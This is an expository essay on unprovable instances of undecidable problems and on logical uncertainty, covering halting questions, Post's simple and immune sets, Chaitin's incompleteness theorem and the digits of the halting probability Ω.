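# Unprovable individual instances and logical uncertainty in bounded reasoners

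## What does it mean to settle an instance, and what is logical uncertainty?

Mathematical logic studies which statements follow from which axioms. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that contains basic arithmetic, and whose consequences a program can list, leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted. Computability theory studies which questions a computer program can answer. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Both theorems guarantee that some questions go unanswered, but they don't give the number of such questions or a rule for how strongly to believe an unproved answer.

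Yes-or-no questions can be hard to settle for different reasons. Is the 10^100th decimal digit of π a 7? Does a particular program ever halt? Is the 10^100th binary digit of the halting probability Ω a 1, where Ω is the chance that a program with bits chosen by coin flips halts on a fixed universal machine?

Known algorithms can compute π to any number of digits, so they would answer the question about π given enough time. But the calculation would outlast every computer that anyone could build.

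The obvious way to find out whether a program halts is to run it. If it halts, the answer is yes, but however long it has run without halting, it may still halt later. For example, a program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first one that is not a sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is equivalent to the claim that this program runs forever, and running it can never confirm that. Sometimes an argument can show that a program never halts, as when its only instruction is to return to its start, but no general method finds such an argument for every program that runs forever.

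In general, no finite computation can confirm either value, 0 or 1, for a digit of Ω. We can approximate Ω from below by running more and more programs and adding up the probabilities of those that have halted so far. The total climbs towards Ω, but a program that halts late can still change a distant digit from 0 to 1 or, through a carry, from 1 to 0.

### Formal theories and what they prove

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof whose theorems a program can list. The program can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a correct proof, and print the last line of those that are. Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers, is a formal theory. So is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which suffices for most of ordinary mathematics. The collection of all true statements of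 arithmetic contains an answer to every question about numbers, but it is not a formal theory because no program can list it.

A theory is sound if it proves no false statement of arithmetic. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which is only the absence of contradictions. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" does not create a contradiction. But the enlarged theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will find one and halt, even though that program runs forever. A proof is therefore a reliable answer to a halting question only if the theory behind it proves no false statements about halting.

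An instance is one question in an infinite family, such as whether program number 17 halts. A theory settles an instance when it proves the answer, yes or no. A statement that a theory neither proves nor refutes is independent of that theory.

Which statements a theory can prove depends a good deal on their form. A Σ1 sentence ("sigma-one") claims that some search succeeds, where a finite calculation can check each candidate. The standard example is "this program halts." A Π1 sentence ("pi-one") claims that such a search never succeeds, as in "this program never halts" or Goldbach's conjecture. The negation of either is a sentence of the other form. A claim about a digit of π can be written in both forms, because the calculation must end and can produce only one digit. The claim that a digit of Ω is 1 is more complicated than either form. It means that from some stage on, the digit in the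 running total stays at 1 forever. Even someone who knew the correct stage could not check this, because the claim covers every later stage too.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, as does any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. For example, suppose a program halts after 4,000 steps. A complete record of the run is a finite list of machine states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule. PA can check each step by a calculation with particular numbers, and the 4,000 calculations together make a proof, possibly a very long one, that the program halts.

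A program that runs forever has no such finite record. A proof that it never halts must cover all the steps at once, for instance by showing that some quantity starts positive and only grows, when halting would require it to reach zero. PA can prove this for many programs that run forever, but not for all of them, and the proof of this limit uses Turing's theorem.

Turing proved by contradiction that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run halts. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "runs forever". Given its own text, D halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

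Suppose a sound theory, whose theorems a program can list, proved every true sentence of the form "program p never halts". We could then decide whether any program p halts by running p while listing the theorems. Either p would halt or "p never halts" would appear in the list, and soundness would make the answer correct. But Turing proved that no program can decide halting, so there is at least one program p that never halts and for which the theory does not prove "p never halts". Since the theory is sound, it does not prove that p halts either, so "p never halts" is independent of the theory.

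If the halting of some program is independent of PA, then the program never halts, because PA can prove that a program halts whenever it does. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would therefore also show that the conjecture is true, though the proof would need assumptions beyond PA. With the digits of Ω, however, we cannot infer whether a digit is 0 or 1 from the fact that a theory leaves it open.

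### Undecidable families and unprovable sentences

Logicians use the word "undecidable" in different senses for families of questions and for single statements. An infinite family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. The halting problem is such a family. A single question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

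Any finite set of instances is also decidable. For example, there are 2^1000 possible tables of answers to whether each of the first thousand programs in some numbering halts. One of these tables is correct, and a program that looks up answers in it handles all thousand instances. A problem can therefore be undecidable only if it has infinitely many instances.

Unprovability is a property of a single sentence relative to a particular theory. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is the statement that a certain kind of number sequence eventually reaches 0 whatever number it starts from, though it can grow enormous first. ZF proves the theorem, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot. PA still settles every individual instance, because the statement that the sequence from a particular starting number reaches 0 is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves all of those.

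Any true statement of arithmetic can be proved in some sound theory, namely PA with that statement added as an axiom. But no single sound formal theory settles every instance of an undecidable family, because an algorithm could then decide the family by listing the theory's theorems.

The converse does not hold. In one rather artificial family, question n is "is PA consistent?" for every n. Assuming that PA is consistent, a program that always prints "yes" answers every question correctly, so the family is decidable, but PA settles none of the questions. A theory's failure to settle instances therefore doesn't prove that the family is hard for programs.

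### Logical uncertainty

Most of what people are unsure about is empirical, such as whether it will rain or who took the keys, and observation reduces this uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, which more thinking could reduce. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent inside the world it reasons about, describes an imaginary video-game player, Alexei, who has no logical uncertainty. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every input would produce. Real reasoners do have logical uncertainty. For example, a person can know the definition of π without knowing its 87,653rd digit.

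A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians, who model rational belief with probability theory, require credences to obey the probability axioms. These axioms give every logical truth probability 1 and imply that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this to the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, given the rest of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the credence in φ must be 0. In both cases, the axioms rule out the credence that seems sensible before any calculation, which is about 10 per cent.

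The standard defence of the axioms appeals to betting. A credence of 0.1 in φ means regarding ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. Credences are coherent if no series of bets at such prices loses money in every possible state of the world. A true claim about a digit of π holds in every possible state, so a reasoner who sells that ticket for ten cents is certain to lose ninety cents. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells objected to this standard as implausibly high, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Meeting the standard requires certainty about every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

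What the demand requires depends on what counts as a logical truth. If the term covers only the theorems of PA, the axioms don't fix a value for a sentence independent of PA. If it covers every truth of arithmetic, a reasoner would have to be certain of sentences its own theory cannot prove.

I. J. Good saw the difficulty by 1950 and proposed a weaker version of coherence that a reasoner with limited powers could meet. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, gave the example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. That person can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize, so a theory of sensible choice seems to recommend waste.

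In the same year, Ian Hacking traced the problem to the word "possible". He suggested replacing logical possibility with personal possibility, where a state of affairs is possible for a person who does not know it to be false. For someone who has not computed a digit, both 7 and 3 may then be possible, and a credence between 0 and 1 in either value no longer leads to a loss in every possible state.

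In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On the Bayesian account, the anomaly e already had probability 1, so conditioning on it could not raise the probability of the theory h. Daniel Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that h entails e. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he wrote the theory down. Many Bayesians had accepted omniscience as a harmless idealisation for studying empirical learning, and this example counts heavily against that view.

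Garber's remedy was to treat "h entails e" as an atomic sentence, with no internal structure for assigning probabilities. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of assigning true or false to the relevant atomic sentences, so coherence no longer requires certainty about entailments. To make the new sentences behave like entailments, he added the rule that Pr(A and B and "A entails B") must equal Pr(A and "A entails B"). He then proved that some probability function satisfies this rule while giving every entailment sentence a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist gives h a credence of 0.3, "h entails e" a credence of 0.4, and their conjunction a credence of 0.2. When she learns the entailment, her credence in h rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 without any new observation.

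He preferred this to letting credences shift until they are coherent again whenever someone discovers an implication. That looser policy allows the credence in h to rise, fall or stay the same, and in Einstein's case it requires no change, because the probability of e given h was already 1. But the physicist needs a basis for choosing 0.2 and 0.4, and Garber's rules provide almost none.

In 2004, Haim Gaifman tied coherence to limited deduction more directly. His reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited stock of sentences and must respect only the implications established by proofs within that stock. Enlarging the stock adds implications that the reasoner must respect. This standard is realistic for a bounded reasoner, which must state its credences after limited computation, but it is also permissive. A reasoner who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π could give 7 a credence of 0.91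 and each of the other nine digits 0.01, because these values sum to 1 and no implication it has found rules them out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list a further requirement. Where a reasoner knows nothing that bears on a claim, its credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true, which is about 10 per cent for a distant digit of π.

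## When does a theory settle only finitely many instances, and when infinitely many?

Every sound formal theory leaves infinitely many instances of any undecidable family unsettled. Whether it settles finitely or infinitely many instances depends on the family.

Let A be a set of natural numbers, and let instance n be the question of whether n is in A. For the halting problem, A consists of the numbers of the programs that halt. Let T be a sound formal theory at least as strong as PA that can express these questions. A set is listable (also called recursively enumerable or computably enumerable) if some program prints all its members, in any order, and nothing else. The set of theorems of T is listable. So is the set of halting programs, because a single program can run all programs in parallel and print the number of each one that halts.

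### Every undecidable family leaves infinitely many instances open

If A is undecidable, T leaves infinitely many instances unsettled. Suppose instead that T left only three open, numbers 12, 57 and 300. A program could then store the correct answers for those three in a table. For any other number n, it would list the theorems of T until "n is in A" or "n is not in A" appeared. One of them must appear, because T settles everything outside the table, and it must be correct, because T is sound. The program would therefore decide A, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of exceptions.

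For any finite set of questions, a table of the correct answers exists, whether or not anyone knows those answers. Post (1944) made the same point about finite sets of numbers in *Recursively enumerable sets of positive integers and their decision problems*.

Michel (2004), in *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, proves a more familiar but weaker theorem: if A is listable but undecidable, there is at least one n for which "n is not in A" is true but T cannot prove it. The table argument shows that there are infinitely many instances T cannot settle, even if A is not listable. Calude and Păun (1983), in *Independent instances for some undecidable problems*, conjecture that every undecidable problem has an independent instance. The same argument shows that infinitely many exist for any sound theory that can express the problem, but it gives no way to find one.

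### How much of the halting problem a theory settles

A formal theory can settle infinitely many instances of the halting problem, though for some other undecidable problems it can settle only finitely many. Any theory T that extends PA proves every true sentence of the form "p halts", and infinitely many programs halt, so T settles infinitely many instances with the answer yes.

T also proves infinitely many non-halting instances. For example, PA proves by induction that a program whose only line is "go to line 1" never halts. The program starts at line 1, and if it is at line 1 after some number of steps, it is still there after the next. Adding more and more lines that the program never reaches gives infinitely many programs, each with its own number, and the same proof works for all of them.

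This padding also gives infinitely many instances that T leaves open. Suppose T does not settle whether p halts, and let p′ be p with an unreachable line added. PA proves that p′ halts if and only if p does, so T cannot settle p′ without also settling p. Adding more unreachable lines gives infinitely many such programs. T thus settles all of the infinitely many halting programs and infinitely many non-halting ones, but leaves infinitely many other non-halting programs open.

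None of this determines the proportion of instances that T settles, because the proportion depends on how we number the programs. We could put padded copies of the one-line loop at every position except the perfect squares, and all other programs at the squares. There are 1,000 squares up to a million, so T would settle at least 999,000 of the first million instances. If we used padded copies of an unsettled program instead, T would fail to settle at least 999,000 of the first million.

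### Computing an unsettled instance

Given a description of T, a program can produce an instance of the halting problem that T does not settle. Post showed how in 1944. Michel, and Calude and Păun, give versions that use Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can refer to its own text. Michel's version, the easiest to follow, uses a program R that lists the theorems of T and halts if it finds the theorem "R never halts".

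If R halted, T would have proved that R never halts, which would be false. T is sound, so R never halts. R therefore never finds the theorem it is looking for, so T does not prove "R never halts". T does not prove "R halts" either, because that is false. Whether R halts is therefore independent of T, although we worked out the answer by assuming that T is sound.

The true answer to an independent halting question is always no. Calude and Păun apply their construction to Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to solve in whole numbers. Their argument produces an equation that has no solution, although T cannot prove this. They claim instead that the equation has a solution and that T cannot prove it has one. This cannot be right, because substituting the solution into the equation is a proof, so PA proves every true statement of this kind.

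We can add "R never halts" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory T₁ is still sound, and it settles whether R halts. But a program can list the theorems of T₁ too, so the same construction produces a program R₁ that lists those theorems and halts if it finds "R₁ never halts". T₁ does not settle whether R₁ halts. Adding "R₁ never halts" as an axiom gives T₂, which does not settle whether R₂ halts, and so on. We could also add the whole infinite series of axioms at once. A program can generate them, so the result is again a sound formal theory, and the construction yields an instance that this theory does not settle.

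Post concluded from this that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative", and he expected mathematics to turn back from axioms towards meaning and truth. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Producing the next axiom takes no creativity, since a program can do it. It is harder to know that the axiom is true, because that depends on T being sound. If T proves false statements, R may halt, which would make the new axiom false. Post observed that there is no general method for telling whether a listable set of non-halting claims contains only true ones. The conclusion that mathematicians can do what no program can needs the further premise that they can recognise sound theories in cases where every program fails.

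### Immune sets

T proves infinitely many non-halting instances because the non-halting programs include an infinite listable subset, such as the padded loops. Some infinite sets have no infinite listable subset. *Effective bi-immunity and randomness* (Beros, Khan and Kjos-Hanssen, 2016) calls these sets immune, and calls a set bi-immune if both it and its complement are immune.

If A is immune, T proves "n is in A" for only finitely many n. A program can list the theorems of T and print n whenever "n is in A" appears. The printed numbers form a listable set, and because T is sound, all of them belong to A. Since A has no infinite listable subset, the program prints only finitely many numbers. If A is bi-immune, the same argument applies to theorems of the form "n is not in A", so T settles only finitely many instances in total.

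This result holds for every sound formal theory, however strong. Moving from PA to ZF, or adding axioms to ZF, may settle more instances, but the number settled stays finite as long as the theory is sound and a program can list its theorems.

For an infinite set A, every sound formal theory proves only finitely many yes answers exactly when A is immune. If A is not immune, it has an infinite listable subset B. Adding the axiom "n is in A" to PA for every n in B gives a sound formal theory, because a program can list the axioms and all of them are true. This theory proves infinitely many yes answers. A particular theory can still fail on a family that is not immune. For example, PA settles none of the questions in the family where every question is whether PA is consistent.

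A random set of natural numbers is immune with probability 1. Suppose we flip a coin for each natural number n and put n into A if the coin lands heads. For any particular infinite listable set, the probability that all of its members land heads is zero. There are only as many listable sets as there are programs, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A sum of zeros over such a series is still zero, so with probability 1, A contains no infinite listable set. The same is true of its complement, so A is bi-immune. However, a set chosen this way almost certainly has no definition in the language of arithmetic, so the questions about it can't be stated in T. Finding immune sets that arithmetic can define is harder.

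### Simple sets

In the same 1944 paper, Post built a listable set whose complement is immune, and he called such a set simple. For a simple set S, T proves every true statement of the form "n is in S", because a successful search confirms it. But T proves "n is not in S" for only finitely many n, as Post himself stated.

He numbers all the programs that list sets of positive integers and runs them in parallel. The first time program i prints a number greater than 2i, he puts that number into S and takes nothing more from program i.

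S is listable, because the construction lists it. Its complement has no infinite listable subset. If program i lists an infinite set, it must eventually print a number greater than 2i, and S then contains a member of that set. The complement is also infinite, because for every n, at least n + 2 of the numbers from 1 to 2n + 2 are outside S. Programs numbered n + 1 and above contribute only numbers greater than 2n + 2, so any members of S in this range come from the first n programs, which contribute at most one each. With n = 10, for example, at most 10 of the first 22 numbers are in S and at least 12 are not.

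The construction also bounds how many statements of the form "n is not in S" T can prove. Suppose program number i lists the theorems of T and prints n whenever "n is not in S" appears. If the program printed a number greater than 2i, the first such number would go into S, and T would have proved a false statement. So T cannot prove "n is not in S" for any n above 2i, and it proves at most 2i statements of this form. We can compute i from a description of T.

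A set A is effectively immune if there is a computable function f such that whenever program e lists a subset of A, that subset has at most f(e) members. Beros and colleagues credit Raymond Smullyan with first isolating the notion, when he noticed that Post's construction provides such a bound. Gerald Sacks later found a simple set whose complement is not effectively immune. Each sound theory still proves only finitely many non-memberships for Sacks's set, but no program can compute a bound on that number for every sound theory from the theory's description.

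### Difficulty and the number of settled instances

Post was looking for a listable set that is undecidable but easier than the halting problem. His simple set S is not easier. As Beros and colleagues recount, Donald Martin proved that if a listable set has an effectively immune complement, a program that can look up which numbers are in the set can decide the halting problem. Conversely, a program that can look up answers to halting questions can decide S, because n is in S exactly when a certain search succeeds.

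The two problems are therefore equally hard, in the sense that a solution to either gives a solution to the other. Yet T proves infinitely many "no" answers for halting and only finitely many for S. The number of instances that a theory settles depends on how the family distributes its information over separate questions, so it does not measure how hard the family is. As a cruder example, if we insert "is 0 equal to 0?" between every two questions of a bi-immune family, the new family is just as undecidable, but T settles infinitely many of its instances.

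The two problems also differ in whether we can find the instances that T cannot settle. For halting, a program computes R from T. For S, the bound gives only a range that contains some of them. Of the first 4i + 2 numbers, at least 2i + 2 are outside S, and at most 2i of those are 2i or less. So at least two numbers between 2i + 1 and 4i + 2 are outside S, and T cannot prove this for any of them.

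But no program can find such a number for every sound theory. If one could, we could apply it to PA to get a number n₁ outside S, add "n₁ is not in S" as an axiom, get n₂ from the enlarged theory, and continue. The numbers n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on would form an infinite listable subset of the complement of S. But that complement is immune, so it has no such subset.

Post called a listable set creative if a program can always find a new member of its complement, given any program that lists part of that complement. Repeating the search gives an infinite list of members of the complement, so the complement of a creative set is never immune. For this reason, Post described creative and simple sets as "poles apart". The set of halting programs is creative, so the mechanical method that finds an unsettled instance for each theory can also list infinitely many programs that never halt. Some theories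 therefore settle infinitely many non-halting instances.

### Four families compared

Post constructed his simple set for the purpose, but immune sets also arise from more natural questions. A string of bits x is incompressible if no program shorter than x outputs it, which means that its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is at least its length. A search through shorter programs will eventually find one that outputs any given compressible string, so the compressible strings form a listable set. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen use a standard version of Kolmogorov complexity and show that the incompressible strings are immune, so the compressible strings are another simple set.

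The busy beaver value BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes from a blank tape. For any numbers n and k, we can ask whether BB(n) = k. If not, a finite calculation can show it, because either no n-state machine halts at exactly step k or some n-state machine halts later. If so, a proof must show that every n-state machine still running after step k will run forever. T can prove this for only finitely many n, because infinitely many proved values would let us decide the halting problem.

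T can prove the values of only finitely many binary digits of Ω. The digits are Martin-Löf random, which means roughly that they pass every statistical test a program can specify, so the positions of the 1s form a bi-immune set. Beros and colleagues note that every Martin-Löf random set is effectively bi-immune. If program e lists only positions where the digit is 1, or only positions where it is 0, it lists at most e + c of them, where c is a constant.

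The table shows how many correct answers a sound theory T, at least as strong as PA, can prove. The last column gives the property of T that the limit depends on.

| Question | Yes answers that T proves | No answers that T proves | Property needed for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does program p halt? | All | Infinitely many, but infinitely many are missing | Consistency |
| Is string x incompressible? | Finitely many | All | Consistency |
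| Is digit n of Ω a 1? | Finitely many | Finitely many | Soundness |
| Is BB(n) = k? | Finitely many | All | Consistency |

### Where consistency is enough

So far we have assumed that T is sound, but some of the arguments need only consistency. A consistent theory at least as strong as PA cannot prove a false Π1 sentence. If it proved "p never halts" when p does halt, it would also prove that p halts, because PA proves this, and so it would be inconsistent.

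"String x is incompressible", "BB(n) = k" and "n is not in S" are all equivalent to Π1 sentences. If a consistent theory proves one of these sentences, the sentence is true, so the proof that there are only finitely many such theorems still works. Consistency is also enough to show that the program R never halts and that T does not prove this.

This argument does not show that the question about R is independent of T, because a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. For example, the argument does not rule out that PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that R halts. J. Barkley Rosser solved this problem in 1936 with a construction that can be stated as a program. Let R′ search the theorems of T for either "R′ halts" or "R′ never halts", and do the opposite of whichever it finds first. If it finds "R′ never halts", it halts. If it finds "R′ halts", it enters a one-line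 loop. In both cases the search is finite, so PA can prove its result and what R′ does next, which contradicts the theorem that R′ found. If T is consistent, it therefore proves neither statement.

For the digits of Ω, we need to assume soundness because neither "digit n is 1" nor "digit n is 0" is a Π1 sentence in general. If T does not settle a digit, adding the wrong value as an axiom gives a consistent theory that proves a false answer.

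The look-up table argument needs soundness too. Suppose question n in a family is "does program n halt, or is PA inconsistent?" Because PA is consistent, the correct answers are the same as for the halting problem, so the family is undecidable. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory that proves the answer yes to every question in the family. This theory leaves no instance open, but it gives the wrong answer for every program that runs forever.

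## Why can a theory certify so little about randomness?

A sound theory T can prove only finitely many strings incompressible, because the incompressible strings form an immune set. Chaitin's *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974) gives a direct proof that also sets a limit in bits on what T can prove, which immunity alone does not provide.

### Most strings have no short description

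The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a fixed universal machine. Chaitin's example of a simple string is a million copies of 000101, because a short program with a loop can print all 6,000,000 bits. Changing the universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a fixed translator lets one machine run the other's programs.

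Few strings are like Chaitin's example. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 programs with fewer than n bits, and each program prints at most one string. So at least one string of n bits is incompressible. By the same count, fewer than 2^(n−k) programs have fewer than n − k bits, so fewer than 1 in 2^k of the n-bit strings can be compressed by more than k bits. For instance, fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits.

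Chaitin calls strings random if they are incompressible or nearly incompressible, because they have no pattern that a program could exploit. PA can carry out the counting argument, so it proves that some string of 20,000 bits is incompressible. The difficulty is in proving that a particular string is incompressible.

### Chaitin's theorem

To prove that K(x) > L, T must prove that no program of up to L bits outputs x, including programs that are still running. Chaitin proved that for every sound T there is a number L such that T does not prove "K(x) > L" for any string x.

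The proof uses a program P that contains the number L. P lists the theorems of T and checks whether each has the form "K(x) > L" for some particular string x. When it finds the first such theorem, it prints that x and halts.

Most of P is the proof checker for T, which P needs to list the theorems. The rest is the instructions for recognising the right kind of theorem and printing x, plus the number L itself. Writing L down takes only about log₂ L bits, so for large enough L, P has no more than L bits.

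Suppose T proved "K(x) > L" for some string x. P would then find the first theorem of this form and print its x. Since P has at most L bits, K(x) would be at most L, and the theorem would be false. But T is sound, so it proves no such theorem, and P runs forever.

Suppose the proof checker takes 10,000 bits and the overhead about 100, including 14 bits to write L. Then T cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above roughly 10,100. Now suppose we flip a coin 20,000 times and record the results as a string. Fewer than 2^10,101 programs have 10,100 bits or less, so fewer than 1 in 2^9,899 of the 20,000-bit strings have complexity that low. "K(x) > 10,100" is therefore almost certainly true of our string, but T cannot prove it of that string or any other.

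Chaitin compares the proof to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the least natural number that can't be defined in less than N characters". For large N, this phrase defines the number in fewer than N characters, which is a contradiction. P searches for a string that T *proves* to have no short program, so the result is a search that never ends rather than a contradiction.

The limit is close to the best possible. Chaitin shows that about n bits of axioms are both necessary and sufficient to identify every string of complexity up to n. We can add to PA an axiom giving the true value of h, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. This value takes at most n + 1 bits to write. If we run all these programs in parallel until h of them have halted, we know the rest never will, so any string that none of the h programs printed has complexity above n. But the proofs are extremely long, because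 they have to follow the slowest of the h programs until it halts.

### The halting probability

The number h compresses the answers to nearly 2^(n+1) halting questions into n + 1 bits. *Representations of Omega in Number Theory* explains that the same method works for any list of halting answers. For a million programs, the number that halt takes 20 bits to write and is enough to recover all the answers. The list of answers is uncomputable but very far from random. Chaitin's halting probability Ω contains the same information with almost no redundancy.

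The definition of Ω uses a universal machine that reads its program bit by bit, with no end marker. On such a machine, no halting program is the beginning of another, and the programs are called self-delimiting. Ω is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt, where |p| is the length of p in bits.

The probability that a sequence of coin flips begins with p is 2^(−|p|), and no sequence can begin with two different halting programs. The sum is therefore the chance that the flips begin with a halting program. For example, if 10 and 111 were the only halting programs, Ω would be 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, or 0.011 in binary. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, points out that Ω is not the chance that a program drawn at random from the set of all programs halts. The randomness is in the coin flips, which may not begin with a program at all.

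From here on, K(x) refers to self-delimiting programs. The counting argument and Chaitin's theorem still hold, with slightly different constants.

The first n digits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. If Ωₙ is the number that these digits form, then Ω lies between Ωₙ and Ωₙ + 2^(−n). We approximate Ω from below, as before, until the running total passes Ωₙ. Any program of at most n bits that is still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^(−n) to the total and raise it above Ωₙ + 2^(−n), and therefore above Ω.

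If the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has 5,000 bits, for example, the first 5,000 digits of Ω determine whether the conjecture is true. But knowing these digits would help little in practice. Calude, Dinneen and Shu note in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* that the time needed to extract the halting answers from n digits grows faster than any computable function of n.

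The same procedure shows that the first n digits of Ω are incompressible up to a constant. Given these digits, a program can find every halting program of up to n bits, collect their outputs, and print the first string that is not among them. This string has complexity greater than n. Any program that produces the n digits can be extended by a fixed number c of bits to print this string, so K(Ωₙ), the complexity of the first n digits, is greater than n − c.

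### How many digits can a theory determine?

This obstacle also applies to a theory that determines scattered digits without completing a long initial stretch, because those digits would shorten the description of the stretch that contains them.

Suppose T proves the values of k digits, and let N be the furthest position among them. To rebuild the first N digits, a program lists the theorems of T until it has found these k digits, then fills in the other N − k from its own text. It must also contain k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits in self-delimiting form. In total it needs about N − k + 2 log₂ k bits, plus a constant that depends on T. A thousand proved digits would save about 980 bits. But the first N digits have complexity greater than N − c, so the saving is bounded, and therefore k is too.

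Calude and Jürgensen prove the limit for scattered digits in much the same way, but they omit the bits that encode k. As a result, their proof requires more short self-delimiting programs than can exist. Adding about 2 log₂ k bits fixes the proof. *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega* (2016) credits Chaitin and, independently, Muchnik with the theorem that a theory determines only finitely many digits.

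Chaitin worked out an explicit bound for a universal machine written in a dialect of Lisp. As Calude and colleagues report, a theory T can determine at most H(T) + 15,328 digits of that machine's Ω, where H(T) is the length of the shortest program that lists T's theorems. No algorithm computes H(T) for every theory, but the length of any program that lists the theorems can be used instead, which gives a weaker bound. If such a program were 10,000 bits long in this dialect, T could determine at most 25,328 digits.

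Individual digits are also much less informative than initial stretches. According to *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017), the digits in even positions alone give very little useful information. The halting procedure above needs all the digits up to n to determine how much of the total is still missing.

### Sixty-four digits for one machine and none for another

Calude, Dinneen and Shu computed the first 64 digits of Ω for one particular universal machine. Its programs use 7-bit characters, so program lengths are multiples of seven. They generated every program of up to 84 bits and ran each for up to 100 instructions. About 3.2 million programs halted, and the researchers proved that every program still running would run forever.

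This settled the halting problem for programs of up to 84 bits, but it did not give 84 digits of Ω, because longer programs also contribute to the sum. Calude and colleagues proved that the longer programs together add less than 2^(−68), but this could still cause a carry that changes digits as far back as the 65th, so they could guarantee only the first 64. They describe the method as essentially non-scalable because, as programs get longer, no general procedure can prove that the remaining ones never halt.

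For other machines, a theory may not determine even one digit of the halting probability. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) determines none, assuming that every statement of arithmetic ZFC proves is true.

We can use a universal machine U to define a new machine V. Given 0 followed by a program p, V runs p as U would. At the same time, it searches the theorems of ZFC for one of the form "digit n of V's halting probability is k". Kleene's recursion theorem allows V's definition to refer to V in this way. On inputs that begin with 1, V runs forever unless the search succeeds.

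If the search succeeded, V would make every program that had not yet halted loop forever. Only finitely many programs would have halted by then, so V could calculate the total and check digit n. If the digit was not k, V would do nothing more. If it was k, V would halt on one more input, a 1 followed by n − 1 zeros, which would add exactly 2^(−n) to the total and flip digit n. In both cases the theorem would be false. Since ZFC proves no false statements of arithmetic, the search never succeeds, and V runs every program that U does.

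V's halting probability is half of U's, so it is less than 1/2 and its first binary digit is 0. ZFC cannot prove even that this digit is 0. Our argument assumed that ZFC is sound, which ZFC cannot prove.

Calude and colleagues give a stronger version of Solovay's theorem, in which PA can also prove that the machine is universal. Every halting probability below 1/2 belongs to some machine of this kind. The theorem fails above 1/2 because the running total eventually passes 1/2. Since the total never goes down, a finite calculation then proves that the first binary digit is 1.

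Counts of halting programs show that the Ω with 64 known digits is about 0.0079, so it is also the halting probability of one of Solovay's machines. We can prove 64 digits of this number under one definition, but ZFC can prove none of them under another. So how many digits a theory can determine depends on how we define Ω as well as on the theory.

### Does the limit measure a theory's strength?

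Chaitin argued from his theorem to the broad conclusion that axioms with fewer than t bits of information cannot yield a set of theorems containing t bits. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, quotes a later version, in which "ten pounds of axioms" cannot yield "a twenty-pound theorem".

Chaitin's principle is false if the weight of a theorem is the complexity of the sentence. PA proves "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every number n, and only finitely many sentences have complexity below any given bound, so PA has theorems of arbitrarily high complexity. Don Fallis made this objection in 1996. Salehi recounts that Chaitin had already acknowledged the problem in 1992 and restricted his principle to theorems stating that a specific object is complex. The restricted principle is a restatement of his incompleteness theorem.

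Raatikainen identifies a confusion between the complexity of a sentence and the complexity that the sentence asserts. The theory T from the worked example shows the difference when x is an incompressible string of 20,000 bits. With x written out in full, the sentences "x = x" and "K(x) > 10,100" each have a complexity of about 20,000 bits or more, because a program that prints either sentence can easily be changed to print x. T proves the first but not the second, so the obstacle is the need to show that many short programs never print x, rather than the complexity of the sentence.

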